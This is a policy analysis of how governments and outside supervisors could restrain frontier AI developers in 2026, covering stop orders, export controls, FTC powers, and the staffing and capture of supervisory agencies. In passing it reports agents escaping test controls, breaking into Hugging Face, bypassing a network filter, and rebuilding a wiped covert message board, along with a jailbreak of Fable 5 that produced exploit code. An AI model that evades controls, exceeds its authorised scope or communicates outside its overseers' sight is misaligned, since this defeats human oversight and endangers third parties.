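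Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to have more tools to make companies close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". OpenAI's early warnings in May and June support Fathom's objection, because they were good reason to restrict its agents but weak evidence that anyone was about to die or that $1 billion of property was at risk.

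The opposite worry is that a politician could use these orders arbitrarily. The Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee and could choose the official who runs the hearing. The government would need only "adequate evidence" to justify a provisional order, and until a final order replaced it, a court could review it only on a constitutional claim. A developer earning $70 billion a year could lose about $8.6 billion if an order stopped all its sales for 45 days. A government that disliked a company might not need to issue an order, since the threat of one could be enough to win a favour.

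The bill contains substantial protections against this. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the danger had passed. Congress would receive a copy within three days. A federal court in Washington could review final orders, which would stay in force during the review unless the court decided otherwise. The clause would also be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not, for example, use export controls to get around the bill's safeguards.

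Both objections result partly from the bill's single test for every order, although they seem to conflict. The Secretary must make the same finding to limit one internal agent for a fortnight as to shut down the company's main product, even though an order may cover only one use of a model or one group of users. A better law would require stronger evidence for more severe restrictions. Signs that agents were escaping their controls could justify briefly freezing their permissions, while a full shutdown would still require a finding of imminent catastrophe, and the company would have earlier access to a judge.

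According to Crowell & Moring, the AI Kill Switch Act, another federal proposal, would require companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. The first requirement is useful because an order means little if nobody can carry it out. But if the Secretary can order a shutdown only after an incident has occurred, the power would become available even later than the one in the FRONTIER Act.

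Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would start with the strongest powers. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The bill's scope depends heavily on whether a model must have all of these abilities. If one were enough, the agents that broke into Hugging Face might already qualify. The bill is the only proposal here that would protect the public while the government built an agency. However, it would stop low-risk work along with dangerous work, and a slow Congress could prolong the pause for years.

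### Who has stopped frontier work so far

Companies themselves made the decisions to stop frontier work in 2026, except when US officials used export controls against a model. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

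On 20 September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

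These sacrifices weaken the claim that any halt would ruin a developer. But each company decided what to stop and when to restart, and no outsider had to agree that the problem was solved. The July breach showed why outside agreement matters. OpenAI had wiped the agents' message board before it resumed the tests, but the agents built a new one within days, according to a United Nations panel's account that Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise.

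A company can also withdraw a promise to pause. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 omits the company's earlier pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is partly reasonable, because a careful company that stops alone may fall behind a careless one. But in a close race no company has a significant lead, so the exception applies when the pressure to relax safeguards is greatest.

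Financial commitments add to that pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements run for years, and a company that has promised to pay for chips loses money when they sit idle.

### A stop power created by contract

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a way to give outsiders the power to stop a laboratory's activities without waiting for legislation. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could observe and warn but not stop anything. Under the proposal, each laboratory would sign a contract that makes these evaluators supervisors.

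A team inside the laboratory would have the same access as employees. An independent body would pay the team from a common fund that all participating laboratories paid into, so that no company paid its own supervisors directly. The team would take a concern first to a named senior person, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. Its power to stop the laboratory would cover a short published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox. The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss them.

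The contract could also make each step in development depend on completing checks on the last one. The paper calls unfinished checks "review debt". Each laboratory would publish how long it took to build a model, how long an independent team took to review it, and a rule for what the team must finish before work continues. Such a rule might have helped OpenAI, whose staff took about two months to understand the first warnings. A company could still satisfy the rule with a shallow review, so the independent body would define what counts as complete.

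Private supervision has a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread about them and could suspend or expel those that failed the examination. Banks had a strong reason to accept this, because expulsion would cut them off from the system through which banks settled payments. AI developers do not need one another in the same way, so the paper suggests that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business. A cloud provider could have great influence over a laboratory that rents its chips, but it would lose revenue by refusing service.

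The stop power would take effect only once an agreed number of laboratories had joined, as with many treaties, so that it would not penalise the first to sign. The supervisor could impose a short emergency stop, but only the independent body could extend it, and the laboratory would have a right to a fast appeal. The independent body would also review decisions not to act, which addresses the failure at Credit Suisse.

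Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends, and they admit that none of the theories they draw on proves the plan would work. They also acknowledge its main weakness, which is that the contract would bind only willing companies. A laboratory facing a stop that threatened years of work could leave the agreement, reorganise itself or move the work to a country the contract did not reach.

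The drafters could make leaving the agreement harder by requiring a year's notice, during which the supervisor would keep her powers, or by having each laboratory deposit money that it would lose if it defied an order to stop. The deposit would deter a company only while it was worth more than the forbidden step, and a developer might soon grow enough that it no longer was. Competition authorities might also object if rivals agreed to delay one another's products.

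For these reasons Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems needs a statute with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions. Under a licensing law, a developer that rejected supervision would lose its permission to operate, and the government could apply the same condition to companies that had never volunteered. A developer could still move abroad, but a country could refuse to let it sell its models in that country. In the meantime, the contract would give supervisors experience of deciding when to stop a model, which very few people outside the companies now have.

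## Using older laws and voluntary agreements where no supervisor exists

Until Congress passes a law on frontier AI, the US government can restrain developers only through voluntary agreements or laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and it has tried both since 2023.

| Measure | What it can compel | Whom it binds | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Reports on training, security and test results | Developers of the largest models | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
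| Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | Nothing from developers | Federal agencies | OpenAI limited its next release, and Anthropic promised early access |
| Export-control letter, 12 June 2026 | A licence for any foreign person's access | Anthropic, for two models | The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Nothing | Six companies, by promise only | Trump formed the Super Intelligence Force five days later |
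| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, confirmed 30 September 2026 | Documents, written answers and testimony | Companies that receive a formal demand | The commission's chairman joined the Super Intelligence Force |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October 2026 | No powers announced at its launch | No company | Its head said it would review existing law |

### Compulsory reports under a Korean War statute

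Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the President could direct industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied the Act to AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum from LawAI, explains that the order required the Commerce Department to collect ongoing reports from companies that were developing such models or planned to. The reports had to cover how a company trained its models, how it protected their weights, and what it found when experts attacked the models to look for weaknesses.

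By 29 January 2024, three months after the order, Commerce was requiring reports. In September it proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports, but it had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about a year after compulsory reporting began. The revocation did not change Section 705, so a later president could require the same reports if Congress keeps renewing the Act, whose 2019 renewal ran until September 2025.

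Critics argued that the Act was about producing goods, not restricting them, and that AI was not a national emergency. The LawAI memorandum finds these arguments weak, but it accepts that the order used Section 705 in an unusual way. Commerce had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of an industry, whereas Biden's order set no end date for the reporting. The reporting duty also gave officials no power to act on what companies reported. If a company had reported that its model failed a safety test, Commerce could not have used the duty to delay the model's release.

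### The voluntary framework of June 2026

Trump's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, asked frontier developers to cooperate. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners received it. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or approval process.

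The length of access was a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed the signing in late May.

The test concerns cyber capabilities, so a model that gave dangerous biological advice but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The 30 days also depend on a planned release, so the framework does little about a model that its developer uses only internally.

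### The export order against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger tool. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few vetted partners for defensive work.

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the department. The letter required the company to stop every foreign national from using either model, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

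The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation. Wilfully breaking export-control law is a crime. Commerce had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says that nobody had previously enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

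According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the letter cited two grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports for military intelligence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details.

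The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein sets out the competing accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit.

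Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for the government to refute with its own tests. In August, five senators still described the episode as a response to an undisclosed concern that officials later called a narrow jailbreak (a method of bypassing a model's safeguards). Their letter accepts that the administration may have had real security concerns (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

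Commerce restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, as DW reported from a letter that Reuters had seen. Commerce kept the right to reimpose a licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* notes that their exact terms remain undisclosed. (The law firm represented a customer that sued over the order.)

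Anthropic published four broader promises of its own: to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a common industry standard. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The export order therefore led Anthropic to accept reporting and cooperation duties that no federal AI law imposes.

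### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export rules cover the transfer of technology abroad and its release to a foreign person inside the United States. Model weights fit these rules fairly well, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. An ordinary customer, however, sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer without ever receiving the weights.

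Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this exchange a release is a considerable stretch. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as release. The rules on releases inside the country also exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it.

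Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory with access to a model can copy much of its ability by distillation, or that an answer which helps someone build a controlled hacking tool is itself controlled technology. The second argument is more convincing, but it would cover only dangerous answers, while the June letter restricted all foreign use. The House of Representatives apparently doubted that existing law covered remote use, since it passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to such use.

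Four House members, two from each party, also questioned the department's procedure. In a letter on 18 June, they asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act, who could restore access, and by what criteria (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Two of the letter's signatories, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would limit such uses of export controls.

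Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce can therefore send another such letter before any court has ruled on whether the first was lawful.

### Why courts may reject new uses of old statutes

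Recent Supreme Court decisions have made it riskier for agencies to rely on old or vague laws. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a general clause on reducing emissions to shift the country's power generation away from coal. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court also ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts had since 1984 accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Judges may still consider an agency's expertise, but they must decide for themselves what a word such as "export" means. A compulsory licensing system for all frontier models, based on a law about exports or wartime production, would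 be vulnerable under both decisions.

A company that wanted to challenge an export order would still face obstacles. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency, and judges are often cautious in national security cases. The company would also have to challenge the same officials who could grant it a licence, so it may prefer to negotiate, especially while its product is offline.

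### What the order achieved

The main advantage of export law was speed. The Commerce Department acted three days after Anthropic released the models, and within 18 days it had obtained a stronger safeguard and promises about future ones. The European Commission had no power to restrict a model until August.

The disadvantages came from using such a severe measure without published standards. The government had few formal steps between the voluntary cooperation offered in Executive Order 14409 and the export letter, which caused a worldwide shutdown. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether officials can now switch off an American laboratory's model whenever somebody finds a vulnerability. The concern is reasonable because all software has vulnerabilities. The FRONTIER Act's test of an imminent catastrophic risk would probably have ruled out the export letter, at least on Anthropic's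 account of the facts.

Other companies also couldn't tell whether the same rule applied to them. Rozenshtein points out that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable abilities, and had already tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Without a published standard, outsiders can't rule out that officials acted out of hostility, though none of this proves they did. By September Lutnick was saying "We trust Anthropic" and "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). A supervisor should be able to tell a company what it must do to satisfy the law, whether or not officials trust it.

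The order may also have put pressure on other developers to comply with voluntary requests. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards a repeatable process, according to Mayer Brown, and Axios reports that the company considered the government's reviews unsustainable. No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI, but it had just seen the order imposed on a competitor. The five senators asked what legal authority the administration relied on when it informally told companies to change their models, especially if it mentioned export controls as the alternative. They wanted Congress to write a statute.

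CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls encourage buyers to choose foreign products. The senators report that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the order. The rise shows what investors expected, but it is weak evidence that many customers switched during an 18-day interruption.

Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on law and technical facts. Kessler told Congress that the export controls were a step towards objective standards across government, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026).

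### The trade commission, the Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has broad powers to gather information. It can order companies to file special reports without accusing them of anything, and it can demand documents and testimony in an investigation. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand.

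On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) says the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach.

The FTC could collect much of the information that Biden's order required, but acting on it would be harder. The law forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. That test is better suited to leaks of customers' data than to the risk that a model might one day help somebody make a weapon. A deception claim is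 more promising, because a company that advertises safety measures it does not use may mislead its customers. For a first offence, however, the FTC can usually obtain only an order to stop, with fines if the company later disobeys.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

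The agreement appears to have no legal force, and Trump describes it as the industry regulating itself, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. It may still have an indirect legal effect, because the FTC has pursued companies that broke their published privacy promises and could try the same argument against a signatory that told customers it accepted outside audits and then refused them.

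Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and the other members are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, defence official Emil Michael and federal personnel chief Scott Kupor. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, but the announcement gave it no stated authority over developers and no role in enforcing the Accord. Clayton said it would examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. He cited finance, where regulators and companies had worked out risk models together. But financial regulators can enforce their rules, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

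### Where older laws fit the risk

Another problem with applying export law to frontier AI is that the rules generally do not cover software published without restrictions, as the LawAI memorandum explains. A developer that posted its model's weights online for anyone to copy could therefore fall outside them. Commerce was able to restrict Fable 5, a service that Anthropic monitored and could switch off, but it would have had much weaker authority over a free release that nobody could recall.

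Nationality is also a poor guide to danger. The June letter, as written, would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem. Export rules also do not deal with an agent that escapes from a test and attacks an American company. Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to prioritize computer-crime laws when people use AI to break into systems. But the main federal hacking law generally requires that a person intentionally gained access, which would be hard to prove if nobody told the agent to attack.

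These laws are more useful for narrower purposes. Export controls could restrict the transfer of unpublished weights to a foreign laboratory, and Section 705 could restore compulsory reporting while Congress debates a permanent law. Another part of the Defense Production Act, Section 708, lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The LawAI memorandum suggests using it for agreements to share information about dangerous capabilities, pause larger training runs or limit how fast they grow. The antitrust defence could remove one legal obstacle to the kind of collective slowdown that Amodei and Altman said in September that they supported, but a company could still refuse to join.

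## The supervisor's staff, funding and independence

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine AI developers. The unit responsible for the most capable models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team that small can't test every new model, read every risk report and fight a contested case at the same time, so some of its powers will go unused. Even a larger team might hesitate to use its powers if its members hoped to work for the companies later or expected a minister to overrule them.

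### How many people the AI Office has

Press reports from the summer of 2026 give staff figures for the European Commission's AI Office ranging from 35 to 145, mostly because they count different groups. Dagens PS, a Swedish business site, cites a Commission official who put the whole office at about 145 people. Two of its six units do most of the enforcement. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other, known as A3, oversees the safety of the most capable models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined figure of 71 for the two units. The Croatian site tportal, citing Politico, reports 37 officials in A3 alone, and Dagens PS reports about 35.

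Two other figures match these less closely. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told a member of the European Parliament that more than 40 people worked in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). She answered before August and may have counted temporary staff or people who have since left. The Associated Press wrote that the Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people". That is close both to A3's existing size and to the roughly 40 contract posts that Politis expects the two units to gain during 2027, so the AP probably described either the existing staff or the expected posts as new staff.

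In May 2024 the Commission announced that the Office would employ over 140 people when it opened that June (Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024)), but Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, later counted about 85, of whom some 30 worked on the AI Act (European Business Review). If his figure dates from December 2024, when he was campaigning for a larger staff, the Office grew by about 70 per cent over the next 20 months. At that rate its staff would double roughly every 26 months, while the abilities of the models it oversees have doubled every few months.

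The AI Office's workload has also grown. The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act made the Office responsible for AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and for those inside the largest online platforms. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported plans for 53 more people to handle such duties. New recruits may therefore do little to relieve the staff who supervise frontier models.

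### Staff for each company

In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. A fictional scenario from ARI gives an AI company, the twelfth in a future federal regime, a permanent team of 10 to 12 examiners. The number of staff per developer in the EU depends on how many developers A3 has to follow closely. Ten is plausible, since the list would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral AI and at least two Chinese companies.

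| Supervisor | Companies | Total staff | Staff per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, largest banks, 2014 | 8 | 120 to 160 | 15 to 20 |
| ARI's scenario | 12 | 120 to 144 | 10 to 12 |
| AI Office's unit A3, August 2026 | 10 (assumed) | 36 | 3.6 |
| The same unit with 160 people | 10 (assumed) | 160 | 16 |

The last row shows the staffing that the Office's critics want. Christoph cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks repeated the number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Dagens PS cites an outside estimate of more than 150. At the Federal Reserve's ratio of staff to companies, A3's current staff could cover two companies.

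The comparison is rough. The largest banks have far more employees and business lines than an AI laboratory, so a laboratory may need fewer examiners. But A3's 36 people also write guidance and deal with companies that want to sign the Code of Practice, so fewer than 36 are available for examinations. AI Founders expects enforcement to be selective and to start mostly from complaints. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should resist devoting all its resources to cyberattacks and loss of control, because it shouldn't set its priorities by headlines. She is right that other risks matter, but a unit this small can't cover every risk.

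### Why posts stayed empty

A3 had no permanent head from the Office's opening in June 2024 until the end of 2025. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole Office, managed A3 in the meantime, including during its work on the Code of Practice. In December 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that Delescluse had been chosen to lead A3. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of telecoms policy but, according to tportal, none in AI safety.

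The European Commission had still not filled the post of lead scientific adviser in May 2025, despite dozens of applications (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, now has the job. The Commission closed applications for an advisory forum in September 2025 but did not appoint its members until June 2026.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described the obstacles to recruitment in September 2025. The Office advertised lightly taxed salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. Recruits must be EU citizens, and officials feel informal pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs. The Office attracted people from Google and Oxford, but at least two of its staff left in 2025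 for Britain's AI Security Institute.

The British institute can pay more than normal civil-service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* notes that within three months of the institute's founding, its recruits had more than 50 years' combined experience at frontier laboratories. The work itself may be part of the attraction, because British staff test models and publish research, whereas a regulator's staff must also build cases that hold up in court.

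### What the British and American testers can spend

The US testing body, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million. At $1.35 to the pound, that is $89 million, almost nine times CAISI's. The Associated Press puts the ratio at about eight, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six, perhaps because the latter counts other money that CAISI receives.

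CAISI still has highly regarded researchers, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. But ten engineers on million-dollar pay packages would use up its whole budget. Transformer found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses discovered by the British testers and none by CAISI. This suggests CAISI may be finding fewer weaknesses, though companies choose what those documents include, and CAISI may have reported some privately.

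### Levies and the New York office

Financial regulators often charge the firms they supervise instead of relying on taxpayers. New York's Department of Financial Services, for example, recovers its costs from banks and insurers. The state placed its frontier AI office inside the department, and the amended RAISE Act lets the office charge large developers fees. The office will also publish annual reports. The department's staff already know how to examine companies and keep their documents confidential, which a new agency would take years to learn. But their expertise is in finance, so the office must still compete for people who understand AI training.

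A levy set as a share of revenue also grows with the industry, whereas fees that only recover costs don't rise until officials ask for a larger budget. At 0.1 per cent, OpenAI would have owed $6 million on its 2024 annualised revenue and about $70 million on the unconfirmed figure for September 2026. The supervisor might not need all of that, so the law could cap the total and let the supervisor save any surplus for an emergency.

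The EU's Digital Services Act charges large platforms a supervisory fee but caps it at 0.05 per cent of worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. Several AI developers spend more than they earn, and a fee based on profit would raise nothing from them while they are growing fastest.

Supervisors can also become dependent on the firms that pay them. The US Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the lenders it oversaw, which could switch to another regulator by changing their charter type. A Senate investigation reported in 2011 that Washington Mutual, which collapsed in 2008, had supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue. A levy on AI developers should therefore be compulsory, and no developer should be able to choose a different supervisor.

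### Pay, secondments and software

A supervisor could afford good salaries. Paying 150 specialists $300,000 each would cost $45 million a year, less than six hours of revenue for a company that takes in $70 billion a year. It would be harder to persuade a government to exempt one agency from its pay scales. Even $300,000 is well below what the companies offer, but many of Britain's testers accepted a pay cut, so a supervisor may not have to match them.

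*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry-funded body under a federal agency, similar to FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American securities dealers under the Securities and Exchange Commission's oversight. The body would not be bound by government pay rules, so it could pay market wages. Every member company would have a seat on its board, alongside agency-approved independent directors, and laboratories would lend it research and safety staff to help write audit rules. Lawfare presents the model as a replacement for the improvised restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

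The proposal acknowledges the risk of capture but argues that companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying. They do, but that doesn't justify letting seconded employees write rules for the company they will return to. A secondee could explain how training runs work without voting on the rules or seeing a competitor's files. Universities and foreign testing institutes could also lend experts with fewer conflicts of interest.

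Software can reduce the number of staff a supervisor needs. FINRA's computers scan reports of all transactions in US securities markets for signs of manipulation. An AI supervisor could do the same with standard records of what agents did and which safeguards stopped them. If a company ran ten million agent tasks a day and software flagged one in 100,000, five people could review the 100 flagged cases by handling 20 each. The software would catch only what its designers thought to look for, and might have missed the messages that OpenAI's agents left one another before the Hugging Face breach.

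### Capture through money and through a shared outlook

A supervisor can come to favour the companies' interests for two main reasons. Examiners may go easy on a firm that could later employ them at several times their salary. They may also spend so much time with its staff, whom they like and admire, that they start to see its problems as the firm does. Both risks are greater for supervisors than for officials who apply fixed rules, because supervisors have more discretion and do much of their work in secret.

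Evidence from banking gives limited support to the first explanation. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used published CVs to follow the careers of American bank regulators. More of them moved to the private sector when enforcement was intense, which suggests that firms hired them for their knowledge of the rules. If regulators won jobs by being lenient, more should have moved when enforcement was light. Agarwal and colleagues, whose study of alternating examiners showed that state officials were more lenient than federal ones, found no sign that future jobs explained the difference. State examiners gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources.

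These results don't rule out favours in individual cases, but they suggest that a supervisor's greater problem may be losing its experts. Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators left for the private sector during booms, and that better-educated ones left sooner. AI supervisors are trying to keep educated staff during an AI boom.

Whether supervisors share the outlook of the firms they oversee is harder to measure. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study what its supervisors had missed. Staff described deferring to the banks and being reluctant to speak up. These accounts, like the interviews after Silicon Valley Bank's failure, are recollections from people explaining a disaster, but staff made similar complaints in both inquiries, 14 years apart.

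Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned the industry's influence over academics, and nine mentioned its control of information. Seven described officials who deferred to companies because of the companies' prestige. These are opinions about US policymaking, and the country had no frontier AI supervisor to observe. Control of information is probably the form of influence most relevant to supervision, since examiners learn most of what they know from the company.

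AI examiners and the people they question often come from the same small group of researchers, but that doesn't always make the examiners lenient. Mint's columnist reports that British testers privately worry about new models and that many want more government intervention. A more specific risk is that a tester that relies on voluntary access could soften its reports, even if nobody there is corrupt, because a company it embarrassed could decline to share its next model.

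### What Wills's countermeasures cost

Wills lists several defences against capture, most of them from banking. One is to move supervisors between companies at least every five years. Five years is a long time in AI, since ChatGPT is only four years old, but faster rotation wastes expertise. If an examiner needs six months to learn how a laboratory works, she spends a tenth of her time learning if she moves every five years and a quarter if she moves every two. An agency could lose less expertise by replacing one or two members of a team at a time.

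Wills would also make supervisors wait several years before joining a company they had supervised. In the United States, senior bank examiners must wait one year. A longer ban could make recruitment very difficult. If a researcher could earn $1 million a year at a laboratory and $200,000 elsewhere, a three-year ban would cost her $2.4 million. A longer ban would also conflict with rotating examiners among companies, because an examiner who had worked on every frontier developer could join none of them during the ban. A one-year ban, with the agency paying the examiner's salary, would be a reasonable start.

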